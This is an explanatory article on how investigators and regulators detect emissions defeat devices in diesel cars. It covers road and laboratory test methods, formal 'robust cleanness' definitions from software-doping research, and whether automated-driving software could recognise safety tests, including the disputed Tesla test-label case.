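Thompson and colleagues put a portable gas analyser in each car and sampled the exhaust while driving. They chose five routes: a motorway between Los Angeles and its eastern suburbs, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road up and down Mount Baldy. They generally measured the most NOx on the mountain and the least on flat motorway.

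They also drove Vehicle B nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches with the cruise control set to 120 km/h, so testing only in those conditions would have missed the problem.

German first thought a car was malfunctioning, and the researchers suspected their equipment. They kept recalibrating it but got the same results. A malfunctioning car was unlikely, because both high-emitting cars had passed the official test in the regulator's laboratory at El Monte, California.

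Volkswagen then offered a repair, the software update that added the steering-wheel check. German finds it incomprehensible that the company kept the defeat device, since it could have removed the device during this service campaign without anyone knowing.

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) began testing repaired cars in May 2015. According to its compliance letter to Volkswagen of 18 September 2015, a repaired 2012 car emitted less NOx on the road than before, but still far more than expected. CARB's engineers then put the car on rollers, where hills, traffic and weather could not affect the result, and repeatedly drove the middle part of the official American cycle. NOx kept rising, although the catalyst was hot enough to work.

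CARB gave Volkswagen these findings in July. In September, after CARB and the EPA demanded an explanation, the company admitted that the cars contained defeat devices, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *US EPA busts VW on diesel emissions cheat device, VW responds*.

### The seven-step method

In *Catching Defeat Devices*, Bernard, German and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of investigation into a general procedure. They tried it on two diesel Mercedes C-Class cars, a C180 and a C200.

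1. Choose a suspicious model from earlier tests or roadside measurements.
2. Confirm that the car emits too much on the road but passes the official test.
3. Fit enough instruments to show which emission control is behaving differently.
4. Test on the road, moving step by step towards the conditions of the official test.
5. Test in the laboratory, moving step by step towards the conditions of the road.
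6. Compare the results with how the emission controls ought to work.
7. Ask the manufacturer to explain what remains.

Step 2 starts with road tests, because a laboratory test might put the car into a mode that lasts into the next drive. On the road at 2 to 10 °C, the C180's emissions averaged 8.3 times the limit of 0.080 grams per kilometre, and the C200's averaged 6.5 times. Both cars then passed the official test with emissions about 15 per cent below the limit.

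For step 3, Bernard and colleagues used a fairly cheap sensor for NOx and oxygen. It has its own controller and doesn't communicate with the car, so the engine control unit cannot detect it through a data connection. On trips where they also carried a portable analyser, the two methods agreed closely. In the C200 they placed one sensor before the catalyst and one after it. The first measures the NOx the engine produces, which depends mainly on exhaust recirculation, and the difference between the two readings shows how much NOx the urea system removes.

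### Changing one condition at a time

In the laboratory, the team repeated the official European cycle with small changes.

| Change to the official test | Car | NOx (g/km) | Multiple of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C200 | 0.068 | 0.9 |
| None | C180 | 0.069 | 0.9 |
| Steering wheel turned and reverse engaged before the start, seat belt fastened, boot closed, diagnostic plug removed | C200 | 0.077 | 1.0 |
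| Air conditioning on | C200 | 0.122 | 1.5 |
| Different preparatory drive the day before | C200 | 0.408 | 5.1 |
| Air at 14 °C | C200 | 0.052 | 0.7 |
| Air at 12 °C | C180 | 0.389 | 4.9 |
| Air at 0 °C | C180 | 0.262 | 3.3 |
| Warm start, engine off for 30 to 45 minutes | C200 | 0.038 | 0.5 |
| Warm start, engine left idling | C200 | 0.202 | 2.5 |
| Warm start, engine off for 10 to 20 minutes | C180 | 0.214 | 2.7 |

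The third row combines five changes that should not affect the exhaust. Combining them saves time, because a single test with no jump in NOx makes all five unlikely to be triggers. If NOx had jumped, the team would have tested each change separately. The team also recommends changing the order of the phases, for example by moving the fast part of the cycle earlier, but did not try this on the Mercedes.

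Some of these results are weaker than they look. The team ran the test with a different preparatory drive only once, because the laboratory was no longer available. They infer a change of strategy between 14 and 12 °C, but they measured one car at 14 °C and the other at 12 °C. The C180 also emitted less at 0 °C than at 12 °C, which a simple temperature threshold cannot explain.

The evidence on duration is better. On a closed track at about 13 °C, the C200 repeated the same lap of town driving 14 times. By the third lap, when the car had been driving for about as long as the official test lasts, the engine and catalyst were warm and NOx was down to 1.4 times the limit. Over the next two laps, the share of exhaust that the engine recirculated fell from 37 to 19 per cent and the engine produced three times as much NOx. The urea system removed some of the extra NOx at first, but from the tenth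 lap it too became less effective. On the last three laps, the car emitted more than eight times the limit.

Speed, air temperature and engine temperature had barely changed since the third lap, so something else must have triggered the increase, such as time, distance or the amount of urea used. Bernard and colleagues suspect that Mercedes wanted the urea tank to last until the next service. For that, the car could use no more than about 1.27 litres of urea per 1,000 km, and its average consumption was levelling off near that rate. They did not ask Mercedes about any of this, so the company's explanation is missing.

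### Reading a high result from a cold road

In one of these tests, on a road at 2 °C, the C180 emitted 0.76 grams of NOx per kilometre, 9.5 times the limit. An investigator who had only this result would probably attribute it to the cold.

Bernard and colleagues also drove a Volkswagen Passat with an engine of the same size over the same 25 km route at 2 °C and estimated its emissions at about 1.7 times the limit. A diesel can therefore stay much cleaner in the cold than the Mercedes did, though the company might reply that its hardware is different.

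The investigator can then test the car in the cold on rollers instead of on the road. At 0 °C, the C180 emitted 0.262 grams over the official cycle on rollers, about a third of its road figure. Cold air alone does not explain the higher road figure, so the way the car was driven must also matter.

A cold catalyst is harder to rule out as the cause. The catalyst removed only half the NOx, and the exhaust entering it averaged 219 °C. Bernard and colleagues expect more than 80 per cent removal above about 200 °C. But 219 °C is only slightly higher, and the average could include many colder minutes. The investigator should look at NOx removal in the minutes when the catalyst was clearly hot.

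The manufacturer may say that it reduces exhaust recirculation in cold weather to prevent condensation. Condensation depends on the temperature in the intake manifold, where air enters the engine, and a warm engine and warm recirculated exhaust both raise that temperature. The investigator could therefore drive until the manifold is as warm as in the laboratory while the outside air stays at 2 °C. If recirculation then returns to its laboratory level, the software is probably responding to the risk of condensation, but if it stays low, the software is probably responding to the outside temperature.

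Bernard and colleagues came close to this test. They started the C180 with a warm engine and drove it on Artemis, a more dynamic urban cycle. The car emitted 0.79 grams per kilometre at 23 °C, 1.24 at 12 °C and 1.60 at 0 °C, which is 20 times the limit. Starting with a warm engine evidently did not prevent the high emissions, but they had no temperature sensor in that car's intake manifold.

Even a complete set of such tests might show only that the car has a thermal window. The investigator would still need evidence that the window's limits follow the temperature limits of the official test before calling it test recognition.

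### Innocent explanations and how to separate them

| Innocent explanation | What it should look like | Further run |
|---|---|---|
| The engine is working harder | NOx rises with load and falls with it | Repeat the road's speeds and slopes on rollers, and compare NOx at equal engine speed and torque |
| The catalyst is cold | NOx starts high and soon falls | Start with a warm engine |
| The particle filter is burning off soot | A temporary rise, usually once every 400 to 800 km | Discard that run and the one after it, then repeat |
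| The catalyst began in an unusual state | Only the first minutes differ | Repeat after the official preparatory drive |
| The car or an instrument is faulty | The official test also gives a bad or inconsistent result | Repeat the official test, then try another instrument and another car |

Load is the hardest of these factors to isolate. In town driving after a cold start, the C200 emitted three times as much NOx over the Artemis cycle as over the official one. Artemis requires harder acceleration, so an exhaust cooler or catalyst that Mercedes had sized for the official test might have been too small. But NOx was also higher at many combinations of engine speed and torque that occur in the official test, which an undersized part does not easily explain.

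A car should run cleaner after a warm start than after a cold one, because a cold catalyst works less well. In American tests, diesels emitted on average only 15 per cent as much NOx after a warm start as after a cold one, but the C180 emitted more after a warm start. Thompson and colleagues found that filter cleaning raised Vehicle A's NOx by between 19 and 90 per cent, far too little to explain emissions at 15 times the limit.

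An investigator should also return to the original conditions at the end of a run. If a steep hill caused NOx to rise, it should fall soon after the road levels out. If NOx stays high until the engine is restarted, the software has probably recorded that the car left the test conditions. Volkswagen's corridors worked this way. Bernard and colleagues consider such a lasting change a clear sign of a defeat device.

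Manufacturers can object to how testers compare road results with official tests. After West Virginia University tested two Fiat Chrysler diesels on the road, the company complained that the researchers had compared the results with only one of five required EPA procedures, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. A tester can answer this objection by running the same cars on the road and on a chassis dynamometer. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder did this with five of the company's Jeeps and Ram pickups in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*.

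These tests don't isolate the effect of a single calibration value. When the C200's emissions rose on the track, recirculation and urea dosing both changed, and each affects how much the other has to reduce NOx. Changing one value in the software and repeating the test is more direct, but other functions may respond to the change, and the result applies only to the conditions tested. These limits help explain why none of the experts' methods fully satisfied the High Court. Testing is better at showing which condition triggers a change than at measuring how much NOx each calibration value adds.

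### Undisclosed tests in the United States

In September 2015, the EPA announced extra tests to supplement its usual checks of manufacturers' results, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015). CARB announced similar tests for diesel cars. Neither agency has published its exact methods. Within weeks, further testing produced evidence of defeat devices in Volkswagen's 3-litre diesels, including a Touareg, a Porsche Cayenne and several Audis, according to CARB's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations*.

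A manufacturer can still predict that the agencies will stay within normal driving conditions, because the legal definition covers only those conditions. It can also expect some of the tests to take place on rollers, where the car doesn't move and nobody steers. Software that recognised rollers in general, rather than a particular cycle, could go undetected in a secret laboratory cycle, but a secret road test would expose it.

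### Real-driving tests in Europe

The EU added a road test to type approval. Manufacturers must also declare any function that weakens or switches off emission controls, a requirement that *Manipulating vehicle emissions* dates to 2016. Bernard and colleagues doubt that authorities can judge these declarations before approval, because doing so would take extensive testing of the kind the team did on the Mercedes.

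The real-driving emissions test takes place in traffic with a portable analyser on board. It is less predictable than a laboratory cycle, but manufacturers still know a good deal about it from the rules. Town driving comes first, then country roads, then motorway. The trip lasts at least 90 minutes, and air temperature, altitude and climbing must stay within published limits. Software could also look for signs of the equipment, such as an open boot, a plug in the diagnostic port or extra pressure in the exhaust pipe, or recognise popular test routes by satellite positioning. Bernard and colleagues list these methods as possibilities and did not find devices that use them.

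A car can also pass the test by averaging high emissions at the start with low emissions later. The town part of the test averages more than 33 km, while the average city trip in Germany is 10 km. Suppose a car emits 300 milligrams of NOx per kilometre for the first 10 km and 33 milligrams per kilometre for the next 23 km. Its average is 114 milligrams per kilometre, the road limit set for 2020. On a 10 km drive to work, the same car would emit 300 milligrams per kilometre, almost four times the laboratory limit.

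### Market surveillance and roadside sensing

In 2015, only some EU member states checked the emissions of cars already in use, and the results had no legal consequences, according to ICCT (2015). After the Volkswagen affair, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models outside the laboratory. LSA Magazine reports that about 90 per cent exceeded the limit and that average emissions were more than six times the limit. ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU* notes that small changes to the test procedure changed emissions dramatically.

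Member states now have to make spot checks, but testing every important model separately would be expensive. Bernard and colleagues calculate that 1,500 variants accounted for 90 per cent of the EU's 2016 car sales, and that grouping similar engines reduces the number of tests needed to about 100. Checking customers' cars prevents a manufacturer from preparing a special test car, but it does little against software that recognises the test if the authority only repeats the official test. Since 2019, outsiders have also been able to commission tests from accredited laboratories. Only results within the published road-test limits can trigger an investigation automatically, so a manufacturer knows which results an authority is free to ignore.

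Roadside remote sensing helps authorities decide what to test. An instrument shines a beam of light through the exhaust of each passing car and estimates the ratio of NOx to carbon dioxide, while a camera records the number plate. The car needs no equipment and gets no signal that it is being measured. But each reading lasts less than a second and may be taken while the car is changing gear or cleaning its filter. ICCT's *Reassessment of Excess NOx from European Diesel Cars* therefore uses averages for whole engine families instead of readings from individual cars.

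A manufacturer could predict some features of a good remote-sensing site, such as a single lane where cars accelerate gently with warm engines. It could also store the coordinates of permanent sites, though authorities can make these less useful by moving the instrument. Remote sensing would still reveal little about the first minutes after a cold start unless authorities placed the instrument near homes or car parks.

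### On-board monitoring

Euro 7 requires new cars to monitor their own exhaust emissions during ordinary driving. If a car measures every trip, there is no separate test for its software to recognise. But the manufacturer can predict everything about the measurement, because it chooses the sensors and controls the software that interprets their signals. It could continuously adjust emissions to stay just below a reporting threshold, or make the monitor under-report them.

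Sensors also miss some emissions. The ones Bernard and colleagues used did not measure during the first minutes of a cold start, because water could have damaged them. On the first lap of the track test, when only the portable analyser was measuring, the C200 emitted almost four times the limit. Authorities will therefore still need to compare a car's own readings with those of an independent instrument, including just after the engine starts.

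The United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules has been working on similar requirements. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) lists a new regulation on on-board monitoring, together with amendments on manipulation strategies, tampering and the scope of the road test. The body planned to vote on them between 10 and 13 March 2026. If approved, they could enter into force in September 2026 at the earliest, because countries have six months from notification to object. Each country must then adopt the rules into its own law.

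## Formal tests for hidden changes in behaviour

An investigator who slightly alters the official test and sees NOx rise has to decide how large a rise is suspicious, because some variation is normal even in a car without cheating software. Computer scientists who study software doping have proposed a rule that sets in advance how far a run may depart from the official test and how much the emissions may then differ.

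### From "reasonable distance" to a definition

Barthe and colleagues started with an informal version. A program is clean if any input within a "reasonable distance" of a standard input leads to an output within a "reasonable distance" of the standard output. They left both distances to a contract, meaning an agreed set of values. D'Argenio and colleagues then wrote the idea as a formula. In its simplest form, a program *P* is robustly clean if the following holds for every standard input *i* and every other input *i′*:

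if *d*<sub>in</sub>(*i*, *i′*) ≤ *k*<sub>in</sub>, then *d*<sub>out</sub>(*P*(*i*), *P*(*i′*)) ≤ *k*<sub>out</sub>

For a diesel car, the symbols have these meanings:

- *i* is the official test cycle, and *i′* is any other cycle.
- *P*(*i*) and *P*(*i′*) are the car's NOx emissions on the two cycles.
- *d*<sub>in</sub> measures how far apart the two cycles are in speed, and *d*<sub>out</sub> how far apart the emissions are.
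- *k*<sub>in</sub> is the largest difference in speed at which the rule still applies.
- *k*<sub>out</sub> is the largest difference in emissions that the rule allows.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car emits 70 mg of NOx per kilometre on the standard cycle. The contract sets *k*<sub>in</sub> at 15 km/h and *k*<sub>out</sub> at 80 mg/km. On any cycle whose speed stays within 15 km/h of the standard cycle at every second, the car may therefore emit up to 150 mg/km. A tester drives such a cycle and measures 210 mg/km, so the car fails.

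Under this rule, a cycle that differs by 1 km/h gets the same allowance as one that differs by 15 km/h. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore also define a graded version, in which a function *f* sets the allowance from the size of the input difference: *d*<sub>out</sub> ≤ *f*(*d*<sub>in</sub>). In the invented example, *f* might allow 5 mg/km plus another 5 for every km/h of difference. A cycle that never differs by more than 4 km/h would then have a ceiling of 95 mg/km, so a result of 130 would pass the flat rule but fail the graded one. The first 5 mg/km covers variation between identical runs. D'Argenio and colleagues added a similar constant when they let the NOx in their model vary at random by up to 10 per cent.

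### Why the rule compares pairs of runs

A single result of 210 mg/km could come from a car that emits 210 everywhere, which would fail the official test but hides nothing, or from a car that emits only 70 when tested. Distinguishing them requires a second run. Computer scientists call a property of several runs taken together a hyperproperty.

A very dirty car can therefore be robustly clean, as long as it is equally dirty in the test. The rule measures consistency, so an official limit is still needed to cap emissions. The rule also applies to differences in either direction, so a car that emits far less outside the test than in it can fail too. An investigator looking for a defeat device can ignore such a failure.

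Software that weakens the emission controls, whether abruptly or gradually, can break a rule that limits the size of the difference in emissions. Biewer and colleagues explain why a simpler rule, forbidding sudden jumps in emissions when the driving changes slightly, would not work. Even if the software switches abruptly, the concentration of NOx in the exhaust rises rapidly but continuously. A manufacturer could also weaken the controls gradually and still end up with a large difference.

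The full definition also covers machines that can give different outputs for the same input. For these machines, every output possible on one cycle must be within *k*<sub>out</sub> of some output possible on the other. A tester sees only one output per run, so they can never check this completely.

Someone with access to the code can go further by joining two copies of the program and analysing them together with existing verification methods, as D'Argenio and colleagues show. They did this for emission controllers a few lines long, which are far simpler than a car's firmware.

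### Two altered cycles on a Nissan

In their 2019 work, Biewer and colleagues tested a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a 1.5-litre Renault diesel engine. They put it on rollers, fitted a portable analyser and drove the 1,180-second New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) to get a reference result. They set *k*<sub>in</sub> at 15 km/h and *k*<sub>out</sub> at 180 mg/km, more than twice the laboratory limit of 80 mg/km.

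They then drove two altered cycles. PowerNEDC raises one acceleration in each of the four repeated town sections from 0.94 to 1.5 metres per second squared. SineNEDC adds a wave to the target speed throughout the cycle, raising and lowering it by up to 5 km/h about every 13 seconds.

A computer cannot feed speeds into a car, so a human driver followed each cycle and the software checked the recorded speeds afterwards. On the reference run, the driver strayed from the published cycle by up to 9 km/h. The two altered runs stayed within 15 and 14 km/h of the speeds driven on the reference run, so both counted as valid.

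The car emitted 180 mg/km on the reference run. It passed on PowerNEDC, with 204 mg/km, but on SineNEDC it emitted 584 mg/km, more than three times the reference result and above the ceiling of 360 mg/km.

Two innocent explanations, higher fuel consumption and filter cleaning, do not easily account for this. The car emitted slightly less carbon dioxide per kilometre on SineNEDC than on the reference run, so it was not burning more fuel overall, although constant changes of speed can raise NOx without raising average consumption. In the West Virginia measurements, filter cleaning raised one car's NOx by at most 90 per cent, and an increase of that size would bring the Nissan only to about 342.

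The experiment has weaknesses. The reference result did not match the car's data sheet, which Biewer and colleagues attribute to a lack of calibration and of optimisation by the manufacturer. They report one result per cycle and do not report what the exhaust recirculation valve was doing. The failure shows that this car's emissions depended heavily on small details of driving, but it does not identify the mechanism.

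The choice of altered cycle also matters. On SineNEDC the Nissan covered only 142 metres more than on the reference run, so this cycle would probably have stayed within a distance corridor like Volkswagen's. A cycle driven steadily 10 km/h faster, which is within the same 15 km/h band as SineNEDC, would be 2 km ahead after 12 minutes and might well leave the corridor. Biewer and colleagues say that their algorithm can also detect devices like those of Volkswagen and Audi, but they do not give the cycles needed.

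### Drivers who are a few seconds late

Comparing speeds second by second causes problems when a human drives. At 0.94 metres per second squared, a car gains about 3.4 km/h every second, so a driver who starts accelerating five seconds late is soon 17 km/h behind, outside a band of 15 km/h. Under the original definition, the rule stops applying then and does not resume when the driver catches up. D'Argenio and colleagues included this provision so that a machine could shut down safely after a harmful input. In a car test, it means that the rule no longer limits emissions after a small delay.

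*Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds a tolerance for time. Two runs match if each speed in one has a similar speed in the other within a few seconds. The test becomes stricter when the tolerance is applied to the driving, because more runs are compared, and more lenient when it is applied to the emissions, because a peak can come slightly early or late without counting as a difference.

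The loosest version ignores the order of events, so it could accept a car whose emissions rise and then fall when they should fall and then rise. A stricter version lets the investigator stretch or compress time but not reorder events. A further refinement links the delay in emissions to the delay in driving. If the driver is two seconds late, the investigator expects the emissions to be about two seconds late too, and shifts the reference curve to match before comparing.

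The team repeated its diesel experiments with the official preparatory drive and a controlled temperature. It reports that, with the time tolerance, the method flagged a case of doping that the original definition had missed. Existing test methods can be extended to the version that ignores order, but the team had no equally direct way to test the version that preserves order.

### Searching for the worst nearby cycle

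The 2019 algorithm can evaluate any cycle, but it offers little help in choosing which of the many cycles within the band to drive. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) address this with falsification, an automated search for an input that breaks a stated rule. The tester first records ordinary drives and uses them to build a model that predicts the car's NOx. A computer uses the model to search for the worst cycle within the band, and the tester then drives that cycle in the real car. If the prediction was wrong, the tester improves the model and repeats the search.

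In the search, each cycle's score is *k*<sub>out</sub> minus the difference between its predicted emissions and the standard result. A score below zero means that the predicted emissions break the rule. The computer changes the cycle at random and keeps every change that lowers the score. It also keeps some changes that raise the score, because otherwise it could get stuck on a cycle whose score is lower than those of similar cycles but not the lowest possible.

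The team tried the first half of this procedure on two diesel Audi A6 cars, one registered in 2020 and the other in 2021. They recorded six drives with a phone app that reads data from the car's diagnostic port, and analysed five of them. For any given speed and acceleration, their model averages the NOx values recorded within 2 km/h of that speed and 2 metres per second squared of that acceleration.

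For *k*<sub>out</sub>, they used the gap between each car's laboratory and road limits, which was 88 mg/km for the older car and 40 mg/km for the newer one.

| Car and altered cycle | NOx on standard cycle (mg/km) | *k*<sub>out</sub> | Ceiling | NOx on altered cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, PowerNEDC | 180, measured | 180 | 360 | 204, measured | Pass |
| Nissan, SineNEDC | 180, measured | 180 | 360 | 584, measured | Fail |
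| Audi 2020, worst cycle found | 86, predicted | 88 | 174 | 182, predicted | Predicted fail |
| Audi 2021, worst cycle found | 9, predicted | 40 | 49 | 11, predicted | Predicted pass |

The paper gives a ceiling of 172 for the older Audi, but the car's reported score of −8 is consistent with a ceiling of 174. That car had already failed a check against the rules for real-driving tests. For the newer car, 100 separate searches found nothing worse than 11 mg/km.

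A search tries several hundred test cycles, and the team capped each search at 3,000. Driving 3,000 cycles on rollers would take about 1,000 hours. If each cycle needed a cold start after a preparatory drive the day before, one car would be busy for about eight years. Rental companies also usually forbid tests on rollers, so an outsider may have to buy or borrow the car. The model reduces the physical work to a few road drives and one laboratory run for each suspicious cycle. Biewer and colleagues left that laboratory run for future work, so the older Audi's result is not a measured violation.

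The model's simplicity also limits what the search can find. Its acceleration window is so wide that the model could hardly distinguish PowerNEDC from the original cycle. It has no memory, so it cannot represent a timer or a corridor.

This method could fail on a Volkswagen with the acoustic condition. Most of the recorded road data would come from the car's normal mode, so the model would predict high NOx on the standard cycle too. The search would then compare two predictions of high NOx and find little difference. An investigator can avoid this by measuring NOx on the standard cycle in a laboratory instead of predicting it. The NOx data should also come from an independent sensor rather than the car's diagnostic port.

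### Choosing the tolerances

Whether a car passes depends heavily on the contract. With a tolerance *k*<sub>out</sub> of 20 mg/km, the Nissan would have failed on PowerNEDC too, and with 410 mg/km it would have passed on both cycles. The older Audi would pass comfortably with the Nissan's tolerance of 180 mg/km.

In the 2019 paper, Biewer and colleagues imagine manufacturers publishing their tolerances, or even advertising them so that buyers could compare cars. An authority could also fix the values by law, which seems safer because manufacturers have a reason to set generous tolerances for themselves. If neither happens, an investigator can choose values so lenient that a failure is still convincing, and the Nissan's result on SineNEDC is a fair example.

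The contract must also define what counts as a small difference in input. The Nissan experiment considered only speed, so two runs at the same speeds had a distance of zero, whatever the temperature or the steering angle. This suits a search for Volkswagen's steering check, because turning the wheel on the rollers leaves the distance at zero and so cannot justify a change in output. But a run at the same speeds at −20 °C would also have a distance of zero, and an engine without any cheating software might fail it. A fairer contract would include temperature and state how many degrees count as much as one km/h. That choice would reopen the dispute over normal conditions that was argued in the courts.

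A contract with several standard tests can contradict itself. Suppose a car emits 40 mg/km on one official cycle and 300 mg/km on another that is always 20 km/h faster. A cycle halfway between them is within 15 km/h of both. With a *k*<sub>out</sub> of 80, the car would have to emit at most 120 mg/km and at least 220 mg/km on that cycle. No car can do both, so an authority should check that a contract can be met before applying it.

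### Where a device could escape, and where an honest car could fail

The rule does not restrict what a car does outside the band. If a manufacturer knows that *k*<sub>in</sub> is 15 km/h, it can write software that switches at 16. A wider band would cover this software, but it would also include harder driving, for which even engines without cheating software need a larger *k*<sub>out</sub>. Smaller cheats could then stay within the larger limit. Keeping *k*<sub>in</sub> secret would help against cheating but would be less fair to honest manufacturers.

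A device can also wait until the test is over. The Fiat 500X's timer runs for 1,600 seconds, but the altered European cycles end after 1,180 seconds, so the Fiat could pass all of them. To catch it, the contract would need a longer standard run, such as the same cycle driven twice without stopping the engine.

Machines that aren't designed to cheat sometimes change their behaviour abruptly too. An engine may switch to another injection pattern above a certain torque for good mechanical reasons, and slightly harder acceleration can cross that point. The rule doesn't distinguish this switch from one designed to cheat. Filter cleaning can also cause a false failure if it happens during the altered run but not the reference run. The investigator can repeat the standard cycle several times to measure how much the car's results vary when the driving stays the same, then set *k*<sub>out</sub> above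 that variation.

### What a fail and a pass establish

Biewer and colleagues proved in 2019 that a robustly clean system passes every test their algorithm can generate. One failed test therefore shows that the car is not robustly clean under the chosen contract, as long as the measurements are sound and the contract can be met. It does not show what caused the difference or whether anyone intended it, so it would not by itself prove that the car has a prohibited device under the law of the EU or England.

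A pass is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that one run produced no violation. Even a long series of passes does not prove that the car is clean. The search adds some assurance because it deliberately looks for the worst case, but the accuracy of the model limits that assurance.

### Braking systems and other driving functions

The same definition could apply to automatic braking. Suppose that in the official test a dummy crosses dry, pale concrete and the car stops in time. An investigator then changes only the surface, to dark asphalt, and compares the speed at impact. If the car now hits the dummy at 30 km/h, the output difference is easy to state. The input difference is harder to state because there is no obvious unit for the distance between two camera scenes. Counting changed pixels would be a poor measure, since a new road surface alters almost all of them but should hardly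 affect the braking. A small child stepping out from behind a parked car matters far more, even though few pixels change.

Biewer, Baum and colleagues had a similar difficulty applying the graded definition to an invented AI system that scores university applicants. Deciding how similar two applicants are is harder than subtracting one speed from another, and researchers are still looking for suitable measures. The team's proposed monitor compares each real applicant with similar hypothetical ones, and a person then judges whether a difference in score is justified. An investigator of driving software could likewise start from recorded traffic scenes, vary details that should not matter, and have engineers review any large differences in the software's behaviour.

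Braking also has a natural discontinuity. At some point the software must either brake or not, so it can properly make an emergency stop in one scene and not in an almost identical one. If the investigator compares brake pressure, a system with no hidden change in behaviour will fail the test near that point. Comparing the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian would be fairer, because the pedestrian should end up unhurt whether they were only just in danger or only just out of it.

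## How driving software could tell a test from ordinary traffic

An engine controller can detect that the car is in a laboratory only from indirect signs, such as a steering wheel that never turns. Driving software could detect a test far more easily, because the inputs it needs for driving also contain information about the test.

| | Engine controller in the diesel cases | Driving system |
|---|---|---|
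| Position | Volkswagen's and Fiat's devices did not use it | Satellite position, often with a detailed map |
| Surroundings | Temperatures, pressures, speeds, steering angle | Camera images, often radar or laser measurements too |
| Test procedure | Published speed profile | Published scenarios, with speeds, paths and types of target |
| Link to the maker | Usually none while driving | Often a permanent data connection |
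| Changes after the test | Mostly in a workshop | By wireless update, possibly the next day |
| Where a switch could be | Instructions and calibration values | Also in the learned values of a neural network |

Driving software could recognize a test track by its location, since there are few tracks and they don't move. Code that reads the car's position would not look suspicious, because the car needs its position to navigate and to check that it is inside its operational design domain. Some makers already change features by location. CarExpert's *Is Tesla modifying cars and software specifically for crash testing* (2022) quotes a hacker known as green, who said that Tesla had disabled a trial version of its driver assistance in downtown Vancouver.

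The test also looks unusual. On a track, the pedestrian is a mannequin on a moving platform and the car ahead is a soft replica. Testing organisations publish specifications for both so that every laboratory uses the same ones. The test car approaches a single target along an empty road at a constant speed, then repeats the approach slightly faster, a sequence that almost never occurs in ordinary traffic.

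The data connection would let a company cheat without any special code. Robotaxi companies employ people who advise a car remotely when it gets stuck. A company could assign its best staff to the car being inspected, even though that car ran the same software as every other. Wireless updates are a separate problem, because a clean result applies only to the software version tested. Rules on updates therefore matter more for automated cars than they did for diesels.

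### What a maker would gain

Volkswagen's cars used less urea and had less wear with their clean mode switched off, and automatic braking has a comparable trade-off. Software that brakes at the slightest sign of a pedestrian will do well on the test track, but on the road it will also brake for shadows and plastic bags, which annoys drivers and can cause rear-end collisions. A dishonest maker could use the sensitive setting on the track and a less sensitive one everywhere else.

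Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, argued shortly after the Volkswagen disclosure that makers of fully automated cars would have little reason to cheat on tests. In Robohub's *What does the VW scandal mean for robocars?* (2015), he predicted that they would insure their own fleets and so pay for every crash that cheating caused. He expected cheating where it pleases customers, such as breaking traffic laws to arrive sooner, and thought small suppliers might lie about their sensors to win a big contract.

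The argument is reasonable for a company that pays for its own crashes, but it applies poorly to driver assistance, where the maker bears less of the cost because a human is supervising, while a good safety rating helps sell the car. A young company that will run out of money without an approval may also give little weight to future claims.

### Good driving has no unit

An investigator can compare a diesel car's two emissions figures, in milligrams per kilometre, with a legal limit, but automated driving has no comparable measure. The draft regulation that a United Nations working party adopted in January 2026 requires a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous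 Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft sets no single performance figure. In minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests.

This flexibility is sensible, because a fixed list of manoeuvres would be easy to tune for and would leave out most of what happens in traffic. But it makes it much harder to prove that the software behaves differently when tested. Suppose a robotaxi takes a junction at 25 km/h during an inspection and at 35 km/h a week later. The software may have detected the inspection and driven more cautiously. It may also have slowed down because a parked van blocked its view, and 35 km/h might be the better speed when the view is clear, since driving more slowly would hold up the traffic behind.

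Failures are also rare, so chance affects the results more than it does in emissions tests. Suppose a braking system fails to stop in 1 per cent of encounters on the track and 3 per cent on the road. An investigator would need about 770 comparable encounters of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. By contrast, a threefold difference in NOx emissions shows up in a couple of drives. The road encounters would also not really be comparable, because pedestrians cross in different ways.

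### No proven case, and one disputed one

No regulator, court or rating body appears to have found that a maker of driving software deliberately designed it to recognize tests. This is mildly reassuring at best, because outsiders can seldom examine the software, and regulators routinely tested Volkswagen's cars for years without noticing the defeat device in them.

In the closest case, green reported in September 2022 that Tesla had added the label "ANCAP" to its cars' code. ANCAP publishes safety ratings for new cars in Australia and New Zealand. The code already had labels for Euro NCAP, the equivalent Korean programme and a Chinese proving ground. According to green, Tesla also gave testing organisations one-off versions of its software with the organisation's name in the title.

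The hacker, green, could not confirm that the labels changed anything in the car. Drive's *Tesla questioned over hidden crash test code* notes that green did not directly allege cheating. ANCAP said it was looking into the claims, and autoevolution's *NHTSA is taking a look into the Tesla code* reported that the American safety regulator, NHTSA, was too. No finding by NHTSA seems to have become public.

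Euro NCAP investigated and found no evidence of cheating. Its programme director, Aled Williams, said he had been told that the labels only identify the region a car is configured for, since traffic signs and laws differ. He said that all production cars contain them and that the ANCAP label appeared when Tesla began selling the Model Y in Australasia. Electrek reported that Tesla "absolutely" denied using satellite positioning to recognise a test track. Green objected that Japan has its own road markings but no such label, so the software must have another way of telling regions apart.

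That objection has some force, but the name of a setting, like Volkswagen's "acoustic condition", is weak evidence until somebody traces what the setting affects. Euro NCAP could not verify the contents of the code. The alternative is to run the same scenario somewhere the maker does not expect. CarExpert offered ANCAP its own Tesla for a test at a random location, and Euro NCAP planned to try to replicate its original tests, but neither seems to have led to a published result. A new location would rule out only recognition by position, because the car would still see the standard mannequin and could recognise the test from that.

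### Specially prepared test cars

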